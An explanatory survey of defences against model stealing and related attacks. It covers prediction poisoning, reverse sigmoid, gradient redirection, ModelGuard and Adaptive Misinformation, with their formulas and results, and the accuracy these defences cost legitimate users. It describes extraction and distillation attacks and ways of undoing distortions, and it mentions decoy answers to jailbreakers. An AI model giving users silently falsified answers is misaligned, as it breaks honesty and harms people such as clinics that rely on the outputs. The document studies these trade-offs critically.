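# Misleading outputs as a defence, and the accuracy that users of deployed models are owed

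## What misleading outputs are meant to do, and what accuracy requires

Some providers of AI models deliberately distort, weaken or falsify some of their models' answers to mislead people who are trying to copy, probe or abuse a model. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where the provider alters the probabilities reported for each label. Other designs alter the written reasoning of language models, or answer requests for dangerous information with plausible but useless responses. All of these defences can conflict with the provider's duty to legitimate users, those who use the model in permitted ways, to give them answers that are correct, consistent and as good as advertised.

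Attackers and legitimate users use the same interface. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, describe a tension between query access and confidentiality. A provider that charges per query wants many queries, but every answer reveals something about a model it wants to keep secret. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, point out that the provider may not know an attack is under way if the attacker's queries resemble ordinary ones.

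Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) observed in *Prediction Poisoning* that a model thief uses predictions differently from an ordinary user, by training a replica on them. Like most later researchers on copying, they hoped that an output could remain good enough to act on while being bad to train on.

### The attacks

In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of a model, called the clone model, on the model's answers to the attacker's queries. Classifiers often return confidence scores, the probabilities they assign to each possible answer, and these can reveal a lot about the model. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the confidence score for an input x is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is a list of d numbers, and w and β together hold d + 1 secret parameters. The attacker computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β, so each answer provides one linear equation in the parameters.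 With d + 1 random queries, the attacker can very probably solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues ran such attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services, and extracted a model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

Simple algebra does not recover a neural network in the same way, so the attacker usually collects many inputs and the model's answers, then trains a clone on them. Orekondy and colleagues sent 50,000 queries to an undefended image classifier with 80.0% accuracy and obtained a clone with 74.6% accuracy. A clone's owner can stop paying for the original, compete with it, or study the clone offline. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists fine-tuning for harmful purposes and preparing further attacks among the uses of a clone.

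Distillation began as an ordinary engineering technique. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes it as a way to compress a model by training a small "student" network to duplicate the outputs of a larger "teacher". For language models, the term covers training one model on text written by another, with or without permission. That text may include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

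Three other attacks have different aims:

- Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker looks for differences between the model's predictions on data it has seen and on data it has not. If the training data came from patients with one disease, a successful guess reveals a diagnosis.
- In a query-based search for adversarial inputs, the attacker changes an input little by little until the model misclassifies it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates score-based searches, which follow changes in the confidence scores, from decision-based ones, which need only the final label. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.
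- Jailbreaking means getting a language model to produce what its provider has tried to prevent. It falls under what a NIST presentation by Vassilev calls misuse, the deliberate circumvention of restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

The purpose of a misleading output depends on the attack. It puts errors into the attacker's training set in extraction and distillation, blurs the differences the attacker looks for in membership inference, and sends an adversarial search in the wrong direction. A jailbreaker who receives a decoy answer, which looks like what he wanted but is useless or false, may stop trying because he thinks he has succeeded.

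A service could instead return less information, but Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) say in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* that omitting confidence scores significantly reduces its usefulness. Omitting them may not stop the attacker either. Orekondy and colleagues found that in many of their experiments, clones trained on the top answer alone (the one with the highest confidence score) came within one percentage point of clones trained on the full scores.

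That last result limits what any defence can achieve, because most customers must receive the top answer intact. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) draws on earlier theoretical work to argue that a reasonably accurate model will always leak enough for extraction. The argument doesn't settle how much effort extraction takes, so a defender can still try to make copying harder. In *Model Privacy* (2025), Wang, Yang and Ding give the example of a secret linear model with d coefficients, which d truthful answers reveal exactly. If the provider adds independent random noise to every answer, the attacker has to average it out, and halving the squared error of the copy takes about twice as many queries. They still consider such noise a weak defence, and recommend distortions that depend on the queries and on the attacker's method.

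### What users need from an answer

"Accurate and reliable" can mean at least six things, and a distortion can damage one while leaving the others alone.

| Meaning | What has to hold | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct top answer | The answer with the highest confidence score is right | Anyone who acts on the label alone, such as the maker of an app that sorts photographs |
| Calibration | Stated probability matches observed frequency: answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time | Anyone who acts only above a threshold, such as a clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist |
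| Correct ranking | The alternatives below the top answer stand in the right order | Anyone who works from a shortlist, such as a doctor choosing what to test for next |
| Consistency | The same input gets the same answer | Software testers, auditors, scientists repeating a measurement |
| Sound reasoning | The steps shown are valid and support the conclusion | Students, programmers and reviewers who check the steps or reuse them |
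| Performance as advertised | The model works as well as the provider's published results suggest | Buyers comparing products, and researchers evaluating them |

A model's top answers can be excellent even when its probabilities are useless. If it reports 99% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time, the photo sorter is unaffected, but the clinic can't pick out the doubtful scans. When scoring defences, Mazeika and colleagues treat classification error as a primary measure of usefulness, but add that users also benefit from a guarantee that the full set of returned probabilities is close to the true set.

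Consistency is hard for an outsider to check. The security organisation OWASP warns in *Input threats*, its guide to attacks on deployed systems, that an AI system in normal operation can produce different outputs from the same input. A user who gets two different answers to the same question therefore cannot conclude that the provider has tampered with either.

Formal work on classifiers deals mostly with the top answer and the distance between sets of probabilities. Sound reasoning is harder to put into a formula, since a small change of wording can make a valid argument invalid.

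### The defender's problem

For an input x, the model computes an output y, and the provider returns y′. The provider chooses y′ to maximise the attacker's loss, meaning the error in whatever the attacker is building or trying to infer. Without any other condition, the best choice would often be a useless output. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of a provider that answers every query with white noise, which prevents copying but also makes the model unusable. The provider therefore also accepts a utility constraint, which limits how far y′ may depart from y. Three forms of this constraint are common, and a provider can combine them.

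- A cap on distance: ‖y′ − y‖₁ ≤ ε. The left side adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities, and ε is the budget. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses this form, as do Mazeika and colleagues.
- An unchanged top answer: argmax y′ = argmax y. Orekondy and colleagues treat it as an optional addition to the distance cap.
- A floor on average accuracy: the expected accuracy must be at least T. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, use this one, and count only inputs from the model's own problem domain.

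Some designs replace the hard limit with an adjustable trade-off. *MISLEADER* (2025) combines the two aims in one objective, with a weight λ that controls how much usefulness the provider gives up for more protection.

A small example shows how much the choice of constraint matters. Suppose a skin classifier assigns 0.60 to a harmless mole, 0.30 to melanoma and 0.10 to some other condition, and the provider has set ε at 0.4. Moving 0.2 of probability from one answer to another uses up the whole budget, because one number falls by 0.2 and another rises by 0.2. The provider could return:

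- 0.80, 0.10, 0.10, which keeps the top answer but makes the model look much surer than it is;
- 0.60, 0.10, 0.30, which keeps the top answer and its score but puts melanoma last;
- 0.40, 0.50, 0.10, which changes the top answer to melanoma.

All three satisfy the distance cap. The first two also satisfy the top-answer rule and do not reduce measured accuracy, though a doctor who reads past the first line might well prefer the third. The distance cap also protects some inputs better than others, because it allows the top answer to change only when the model's lead over the runner-up is no larger than ε. This protects clear photographs but not borderline ones, which are often the cases where people want a second opinion.

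Wang and colleagues offer a more general measure called utility loss, which is the average penalty, over a benign user's queries, for the difference between the true answer and the returned one. The penalty can reflect that user's interest. For the photo sorter it might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise, while for the clinic it would have to punish false confidence. They propose comparing defences only at equal utility loss, much as statisticians compare tests at the same rate of false alarms. This is sensible because almost any defence looks strong if it reduces users' accuracy enough.

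### Who receives the altered output, and who is told

Defences that use misleading outputs differ in whether they alter outputs for everyone or only for suspected attackers. Orekondy and colleagues assume that the defender cannot tell malicious queries from benign ones, so they perturb predictions for all users. This avoids the risk of a detector misjudging a customer, but legitimate users also receive distorted probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi alter answers only for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the data the model was trained to handle, because existing attacks rely heavily on them. Most customers then lose little or no accuracy, but a legitimate request that the detector mistakes for an attack (a false positive) can receive a completely wrong answer.

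The other question is whether the provider tells the user. In silent degradation, the provider lowers the quality of an answer without saying so, while in visible fallback it passes a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user. OWASP lists adding noise to outputs and informing users that a system may be unreliable as possible responses to an attack, but the two conflict when the noise is the defence. A notice lets a wrongly flagged customer rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, and it also lets the attacker discard the bad answers and start again. A provider might instead publish a general warning that some answers are altered, without marking which, but a customer who received an altered answer would still not know to distrust it.

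Misleading outputs are worst for legitimate users when they are selective and secret, and average accuracy can hide the harm almost completely. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 queries each, the undefended model gets 95% of them right, and the provider has set its floor at 94%. The provider can then turn 1,000 correct answers into wrong ones. Spread evenly, that is one extra error per user, which few would notice. But the provider could also make every answer to ten particular users wrong and still meet the floor. A detector tends to concentrate errors on a few users in this way, because whatever makes one of a customer's requests look suspicious is likely to recur in the next.

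The choice of test data can hide even more. *MISLEADER* measures usefulness as agreement with the original model on the defender's own training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi's floor excludes inputs from outside the problem domain, and their system treats anyone who sends an out-of-distribution input as malicious. A rural clinic with an old scanner may have honest reasons to send images unlike anything in the training set. It could receive wrong answers all year without changing the reported figure. Wang and colleagues' definition allows utility loss to be calculated separately for each customer, which would reveal the effect on such a clinic, provided someone had its queries and knew what it used the answers for.

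## Prediction poisoning, which distorts every user's probabilities

The simplest way to make confidence scores less useful to a thief is to make them coarser. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) suggested that services round the scores or leave them out. Rounding to one decimal place turns 0.12, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.31 into 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so the customer loses some detail but never sees a number far from the original score. The thief does not lose much either. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tried rounding on a classifier for 256 kinds of object, and the best clone reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.0% without rounding.

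Leaving the scores out hinders the thief more, and providers do it. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2022 that the OpenAI API returned only the top 2% of the available probabilities, and AI21 Studio only 0.03%. Several research groups have instead tried returning a full but distorted set of scores to every user.

### Reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues added an extra layer after the classifier's output, which changes each score by a fixed formula. If the true score for answer j is y_j, the service returns

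y′_j = α · ( y_j − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(y_j)) − ½ ) )

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse. The other terms are settings:

- β sets the size of the distortion.
- γ sets how quickly the distortion grows as a score moves away from ½.
- α rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The formula subtracts a term that is positive for scores above ½ and negative for scores below it, so high scores fall and low scores rise. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, true scores of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 become about 0.63, 0.17 and 0.20. The top answer stays on top, but its score now suggests much less certainty, and the other two answers have swapped places. This swap happens because the curve slopes downwards over part of its range, which also means that two different true scores can produce the same returned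 score. A thief who knows the formula therefore can't simply invert it. With K possible answers, he might have to consider as many as 2^K combinations for each image.

Lee and colleagues tested the layer on five image datasets and one film-review dataset, allowing the attacker 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the provider's accuracy stayed at 43%, while the share of images on which the clone agreed with the original fell from 48% to 2%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, agreement fell from 82% to 40% and the provider's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

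More answers changed than that two-point loss suggests. On CIFAR-10, the protected model gave the same top answer as the unprotected one for only 85% of images. Accuracy fell so little because most of the changed answers were already wrong, or because new correct answers made up for lost ones. Lee and colleagues explain that the layer tends to keep the label when one class dominates, so the changes fall mainly on images where no class does.

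Lee and colleagues aimed to make attackers ignore the scores, because a clone learns more slowly from labels alone. They did not expect to stop an attacker who did so. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using labels needed 19,200 queries to reach the agreement that undistorted scores gave after 4,800. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to learn, the gap was about 64-fold. They quote commercial prices of $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, at which the attacker's bill for CIFAR-10 rises from $5–$48 to $19–$192. That increase would deter hardly anyone, but a shortage of suitable images might. Lee and colleagues regard real data, such as medical records, as the attacker's scarcest resource.

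### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues aimed at the process by which a clone learns. A neural network trains in many small steps. At each step the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters so that its output moves closer to the answer it is copying. If the returned scores turn that direction aside, each query teaches the clone something slightly wrong. The method, which they call MAD (for "maximizing angular deviation"), works as follows:

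1. The model computes the true scores y for the input.
2. The provider has no access to the clone, so it uses a stand-in network of its own. For each possible answer, it computes how the stand-in's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. These directions form the rows of a matrix G. A clone learning from the true scores would move along Gᵀy, the sum of the rows weighted by the scores.
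3. The provider considers the extreme outputs that give 100% to a single answer. It picks the one, y\*, whose direction Gᵀy\* makes the largest angle θ with Gᵀy. In the formal objective, this means maximising 2(1 − cos θ).
4. It returns a mixture, y′ = (1 − α)y + αy\*, with α as large as the distance budget ‖y′ − y‖₁ ≤ ε allows.

In step 3, Orekondy and colleagues took the shortcut of checking only the extreme outputs because a more general search often settled on poor solutions. Surprisingly, they found that a stand-in with random, untrained parameters worked best. An optional rule keeps the top answer in place. Without it, the method can change labels, so Kariyappa and Qureshi class the method with the defences that trade some accuracy for security.

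The experiments covered six image classifiers, for tasks ranging from handwritten digits to 200 species of bird, and four kinds of attack with 50,000 queries each. The strongest attack sent ordinary photographs that could be unrelated to the provider's training data. On the digits, its clone reached 99.1% accuracy without a defence and 69.8% with MAD, which lowered the provider's own accuracy by less than one point. On the birds, MAD reduced the clone's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the provider's by two points. Random noise strong enough to push the digit clone below 70% greatly reduced the provider's own accuracy, so the careful choice of direction clearly helps.

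The distance budgets behind such results are large, however. The maximum distance between two sets of probabilities is 2, which means all the probability has moved to other answers. To bring the digit clone below 80%, MAD needed a distance of 0.95, which moves almost half the probability. Reverse sigmoid and random noise needed about 1.5. Even with a budget of 1.0, MAD turned the clone's gradient by an average of only 24.9 degrees in a CIFAR-10 test where the provider knew the clone's exact parameters. The clone still moved in roughly the right direction, but learned more slowly. Only at the full budget of 2 did the average turn exceed 90 degrees, so that training made the clone worse.

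### What a user sees

Suppose the true scores for a medical image are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the service returns 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, well below the budgets just described.

Someone who reads only the label is unaffected, since the first answer still has the highest score. But a clinic that acts on the model's answer only above 0.60 would have accepted it at 0.70, and at 0.50 it sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily. A distortion in the other direction, from 0.50 to 0.70, would be worse, because the clinic would skip a necessary referral. A doctor who looks at the runner-up is also misled, because the third condition now appears four times as likely as the second, when the model's original probabilities made it half as likely.

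The clinic could try to correct the scores by comparing them with its own confirmed diagnoses, and might learn that answers returned at 0.50 are right 70% of the time. But that 70% would only be an average. Two images returned at 0.50 may have had true scores of 0.70 and 0.45, and the clinic could not tell them apart.

Any method that lets a customer recover the true probabilities from the returned ones also lets an attacker recover them before training a clone. Prediction poisoning therefore works only to the extent that nobody, including honest customers, can undo the distortion.

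### Gradient redirection and the cost of computing

Orekondy and colleagues describe MAD as adding "minimal overhead" to any classifier, but Mazeika and colleagues disagree. Building the matrix G takes a separate backward pass through the stand-in network for every possible answer, which is ten passes for CIFAR-10 and 200 for the bird classifier. A language model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, so it could need tens or hundreds of thousands. *Isolation and Induction (2023)* also lists heavy computation among the weaknesses of existing defences.

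Mazeika and colleagues' alternative, gradient redirection, starts from a direction z in which the provider would like to push the clone. It then looks for the scores y′ that push furthest that way:

maximise ⟨Gᵀy′, z⟩, subject to ‖y′ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

The objective is the sum of the returned scores, each multiplied by a number from the list Gz that measures how useful that answer is for pushing the clone towards z. To maximise it, the provider adds ε/2 to the score of the most useful answer and takes the same total from the others, starting with the least useful and reducing each score to zero before moving to the next. Suppose the true scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the budget ε is 0.6, and the third answer is the most useful and the second the least. The third gains 0.30, the second loses all its 0.20, and the first loses the remaining 0.10, which gives 0.60, 0 and 0.40. Mazeika and colleagues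 prove that this procedure finds the best solution within the budget.

It also saves most of the computation, because the provider needs only the list Gz and never the whole matrix G. A standard technique called double backpropagation produces the list for roughly the price of three extra forward passes, however many answers there are. Mazeika and colleagues measured the average time per query on an Nvidia A40 processor:

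| Classifier | Possible answers | MAD | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.15 s | 0.04 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.21 s | 0.28 s |
| Birds (CUB200) | 200 | 2.66 s | 0.42 s |

A provider that handled a million bird photographs one at a time would need about 740 processor hours for MAD and about 117 for redirection. Redirection is much faster, but it still adds 0.42 seconds per query, which is a lot for a service that people use interactively.

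Using the same direction z for every query also made the defence stronger, because distortions that each oppose their own query's gradient can cancel out over a whole training run. Training the stand-in network on the attacker's own queries strengthened it further by making the network resemble the clone more closely. However, the experiments made the generous assumption that the attacker sends all his queries in one batch before training. In practice, a provider would see them mixed with everyone else's and wouldn't know which were his.

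With these advantages and a loss of one percentage point in the provider's accuracy, redirection raised the error of a CIFAR-10 clone from 9.0% to 16.4%, and MAD raised it to 12.6%. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the distance instead, the error rose much less at distances that would leave the probabilities fairly intact. An average distance of 0.2, which moves a tenth of the probability, raised the clone's error only to 10.1%. At 0.5, the error reached 15.5% with redirection and 9.5% with MAD. They treat distances above 1.0 as unusable, and reject reverse sigmoid as a practical defence because its distance grows so quickly.

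Redirection can also mark the clone. Mazeika and colleagues steered a clone towards a chosen answer for one secret image, and a provider could later use that answer as evidence of copying. Their demonstration gave the provider full access to the clone's parameters, which it would lack with a real thief, so the result is more a proof of concept than a working tool.

### Attackers who undo the distortion

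Lee and colleagues had considered an attacker who trains a small neural network to reconstruct the true scores from the distorted ones. They gave this attacker 16,670 pairs of true and distorted scores to train on, more help than a real attacker could expect. In this test, reconstruction seemed a waste of effort, because the resulting clone agreed with the original on only 22% of images, while a clone trained on labels alone agreed on 78%.

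D-DAE, an attack that Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, made undoing the distortion look much more promising. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the attacker first trains some small "shadow" models. Because he owns them, he can see their true scores and run the provider's defence on those scores to get distorted versions. He then trains a generative model on the pairs of true and distorted scores to recover the true ones, and applies it to everything the service returns. If he does not know which defence the service uses, a separate detector helps him identify it.

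Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE against the version of MAD that keeps the top answer, with a distance budget of 1.0. On the 256-class object classifier, MAD had reduced the accuracy of a naive attacker's clone from 83.0% to 66.2%, and D-DAE restored it to 80.2%. On the bird classifier, MAD had reduced the clone's accuracy from 71.3% to 49.9%, and D-DAE recovered about half the loss, reaching 60.9%. MAD would still have distorted customers' probabilities just as much.

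Tang and colleagues also devised a stronger attack. The guess at the true scores that minimises squared error is the average of all the true scores that the defence would have turned into the ones returned. An attacker with unlimited computing power could run the defence on every possible set of scores, store the results in a table and look up the matches. Tang and colleagues could not build the complete table, so they filled in only the part near each true prediction. A real attacker would not know where to look, so the test is pessimistic and a poor forecast of ordinary theft. MAD offered practically no protection against this attack, and the clones reached 82.8% on the objects and 71.2% on the birds.

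### ModelGuard

The defence that Tang and colleagues propose starts from the best possible reconstruction and tries to make even that one bad. For N queries and C possible answers, let Y be the true scores, Y′ the returned ones and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction. They prove that

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( 2h(Y|Y′) / NC )

The conditional entropy h(Y|Y′) measures the uncertainty that remains about the true scores once someone has seen the returned ones. No attacker's average squared error can fall below the right-hand side. The provider should therefore leave as much uncertainty as it can, which is the same as minimising the mutual information between Y and Y′, the amount that one reveals about the other. ModelGuard does this while keeping every answer within the distance cap and leaving the top answer unchanged.

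The method gives many different inputs the same output. For each possible label, the service keeps an ordered list of stored outputs. When a new prediction arrives, the service returns the first stored output with that label that is within distance ε of it. If there is none, the service adds the new prediction to the list and returns it unchanged. Suppose the service has stored 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the next image with the same top answer scores 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30. The distance is 0.40, so with ε set to 1.0 the second customer also receives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. An attacker who sees this output can't tell which of the two images it came from. The clinic with its threshold of 0.60 can't tell either, so it now acts on a confidence of 0.70 for the second image, although the model computed 0.55.

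The order of the list matters because it ensures that the same image gets the same scores every time. When Tang and colleagues chose the nearest stored output instead, later additions to the list changed some earlier answers, and an attacker who submitted the same image twice could average the two answers to get closer to the true scores. Consistent answers benefit both the provider and its customers because they leak less and are easier to work with.

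The table gives the accuracy of the best clone produced by any of the attacks. MAD, reverse sigmoid and ModelGuard all had a distance budget of about 1.0 and left the provider's accuracy unchanged.

| Classifier | Provider's accuracy | No defence | Rounding | Reverse sigmoid | MAD | Label only | ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
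| Birds (CUB200) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Against Tang and colleagues' strongest attacks, reverse sigmoid and MAD do little or nothing, and plain rounding does slightly better than either on three of the four classifiers. ModelGuard protects the provider about as well as withholding the scores. On CIFAR-10 no method makes much difference, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, which lets an attacker learn the model from labels alone.

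ModelGuard leaves customers more usable information than withholding the scores does. Tang and colleagues tested whether a customer could still use the returned scores to spot images unlike anything the classifier was built for, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Labels alone score 0.5. ModelGuard kept the result at 0.8 or better up to a budget of 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 up to a budget of 1.5. The test is fairly easy to pass, since familiar images only have to score higher than strange ones on the whole. It does not check whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, or whether the second-ranked answer really is the second most likely.

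ModelGuard also needs little computation, because the service only has to compare each prediction with a stored list. Tang and colleagues found that it added very little to the response time, while MAD and their own earlier variant, ModelGuard-W, slowed the service considerably. ModelGuard-W is the most effective defence against naive attackers but fails against adaptive ones. With it in place, the object clone scored 56.0% under the naive attack and 80.8% under the table-based one.

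### Attackers who use only the labels

A defence that never changes the top answer has no effect on an attacker who ignores the scores. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a clone of an object-recognition model scored 72.5% when trained on labels alone, whether the service used reverse sigmoid, MAD, ModelGuard or no defence. At most, such a defence can leave the attacker no better off than if the service had returned only labels.

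How much accuracy an attacker loses by training a clone on labels alone, without the probability scores, depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that the loss was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 23.4 points on a dataset of 200 bird species. A likely reason is that a full set of scores shows which species look alike, information that a single label lacks.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, studied label-only theft by testing 180 attack set-ups against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Against a classifier with 93.6% accuracy, 45,000 queries using the provider's own training images produced a clone with 95.3%, partly because the clone started with parameters already trained on a large public image collection. With similar images from another public dataset, the clone reached 89.7%. With images from an image generator, and a method for choosing the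 most informative ones, 10,000 queries were enough to reach 78.5%, whereas earlier attacks with artificial images had typically used millions.

Oliynyk and colleagues then tried two defences, one that adds noise to the inputs and one that alters the labels. They let each change about 1% of the labels, reasoning that customers would not accept much more. In most cases the clone lost no more than one percentage point. They conclude that no current proactive defence, meaning one that tries to prevent theft rather than detect or prove it, can protect an image classifier against attackers who use only labels.

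For defences that preserve the top answer, this follows from how they work. The evidence is too limited to extend the claim to all proactive defences. The two defences tested do not include MAD or gradient redirection, and labels alone help an attacker most on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. On the bird classifier, Tang and colleagues' strongest label-only attack still fell 18 points short of a clone trained on unaltered scores. A provider with many classes therefore gains some protection by distorting its scores, but it could get most of that protection by returning only labels, and customers would then know that they had no probability to rely on.

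Defences that can change labels can do better against attackers who use only labels. When Orekondy and colleagues let MAD change the top label, a CIFAR-10 clone trained on labels alone lost nine percentage points of accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues report that gradient redirection also works against these attackers in most settings, though their clones keep more of their accuracy as the distortion grows. But changing labels produces wrong answers on borderline images, even for people who never look at the probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation tries to avoid this by giving wrong answers only to queries that look suspicious.

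## Adaptive Misinformation, which gives wrong answers only to suspicious queries

An attacker who wants to copy a dog-breed classifier may not have many photographs of dogs. In an example from Kariyappa and Qureshi, he sends photographs of cats instead and records which breeds the classifier reports. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, exploits this dependence on out-of-distribution inputs. It returns the classifier's real predictions only for inputs that resemble the training data, and misleading predictions for the rest.

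### How the defence works

The provider needs a detector that estimates how unfamiliar an input is, a second model that gives wrong answers, and a rule for mixing the outputs of the two models.

The detector uses the original classifier's highest confidence score, y_max. Classifiers tend to give high scores to inputs like their training data and lower scores to others, so the detector treats an input as familiar if y_max is above a threshold τ. To widen the gap, Kariyappa and Qureshi train the classifier with a method called outlier exposure. Alongside its ordinary labelled images, the classifier sees a collection of unrelated ones, and learns to spread its probability evenly over all the possible answers for them. The training minimises

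E[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E[ L(f(x′), U) ]

Here f is the classifier, L measures its error, x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, x′ is an unrelated image, U gives every answer the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second aim. For a flower classifier, the unrelated images were photographs of indoor scenes from ImageNet-style collections.

The second model, f̂, learns from the same labelled images to give wrong answers. Its training minimises −log(1 − f̂(x, y)), where f̂(x, y) is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. This loss is smallest when that probability is zero.

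The service then returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

The share of misinformation in the output, α, grows as the classifier's top score falls, and ν sets how abruptly it grows. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the output changes almost completely from true to false as the score drops just past the threshold τ. With τ at 0.70, an image with a top score of 0.71 has an α of about 0.00005 and gets practically the true output, while an image with a top score of 0.69 gets practically the false one.

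Raising τ catches more of the attacker's queries, but also more queries from honest users. (Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the effect the other way round, but their formula implies this direction.) The defence needs one pass through each model and less than doubles the computation. It judges each query separately, so the provider doesn't have to store each customer's history, and an attacker gains nothing by splitting his queries among several accounts.

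### What the experiments measured

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against two attacks, using classifiers trained on MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17 (flowers). KnockoffNets, devised by Orekondy and colleagues, sends the target model 50,000 images from another dataset. Jacobian-based augmentation, or JBDA, starts with 150 genuine images and produces more by altering them slightly, using the clone's errors to choose the changes.

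The paper claims that the defence lowers clone accuracy by "up to 40%" and accuracy for benign users by less than 0.5%. Both figures are in percentage points, since the paper also describes the difference between 63.6% and 14.3% as 49.3%. Those are the accuracies that a clone of the flower classifier reached against prediction poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation, respectively. But at that setting, the provider's own accuracy was about 91%, compared with 98.2% without a defence, so its customers lost about seven points, far more than the claimed half point.

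Using a separate model for the false answers does have an advantage over prediction poisoning. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the distortion in prediction poisoning until the provider's accuracy fell to zero, clones of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50%. The distorted scores remained correlated with the true ones, and the clones learned from the correlation. The outputs of the separate model, f̂, reveal much less about the true scores.

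Later measurements suggest that the flower result is exceptional. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, tested Adaptive Misinformation again at a setting that reduced accuracy for customers very little. The flower clone was 27.2% accurate, compared with 69.9% for a clone of an undefended model. On the four other datasets, the defence lowered the clone's accuracy by only two to eight points. Two of the three researchers had invented Adaptive Misinformation, so careless implementation is an unlikely explanation for these small drops.

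Some of the protection doesn't depend on false answers. Outlier exposure makes the classifier's output on strange images nearly uniform, which gives a thief little to learn from. With the misinformation switched off, a clone of the clothing classifier reached about 39% accuracy when the classifier had been trained with outlier exposure and about 66% without it. A provider could keep this part of the protection while giving everyone honest answers.

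The experiments represented benign users with test images held out from the same collection as the training data, so the images had the same sources and classes. The loss of less than 0.5 points was therefore measured only for customers whose inputs closely resemble the training data.

### Honest customers with unusual inputs

Suppose a patient has a rare form of melanoma, and the skin classifier assigns 0.45 to a harmless mole, 0.35 to melanoma and 0.20 to some other condition. The top answer is wrong, but the low score is a useful warning, and a careful clinic would send the patient to a specialist. Kariyappa and Qureshi mention that engineers can use this kind of detector to pick out difficult inputs for a person to examine. With τ at 0.5, the same low score makes Adaptive Misinformation replace the output with that of a model trained to give the correct answer as little probability as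 possible.

A shop that sorts product photographs would have a similar problem whenever a supplier launched a new product. The classifier would have low confidence on a kettle of unfamiliar design, so the service would file it under the wrong heading. Sending the photograph again would produce the same wrong answer.

Answers with low confidence scores are often wrong anyway, so the customer loses fewer correct answers than the number of altered outputs. However, he may also no longer see that an answer was doubtful. f̂ isn't trained to put a high score on any particular wrong answer, so an attentive customer might notice that its outputs look uncertain. An attacker could notice too, and keep only the confident answers for training his clone. Kariyappa and Qureshi propose to prevent this by sharpening the false probabilities, or smoothing the true ones, until both look equally confident, but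 then the customer can't tell them apart either.

"Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation" acknowledges that its defence, like prediction poisoning, is unsuitable where users rely on confidence scores for later steps. This rules out any clinic that refers patients when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The remaining customers are those who read only the label, and they have the least chance of noticing a false answer.

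### How many of the misled queries come from attackers

Attackers send a small share of most services' traffic, so even with an accurate detector, a service can give more wrong answers to customers than to attackers. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile queries and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The service then gives wrong answers to 950 hostile queries and 9,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than 9% of the wrong answers go to attackers.

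| False-positive rate | Hostile queries misled | Legitimate queries misled | Hostile share of misled queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90.5% |

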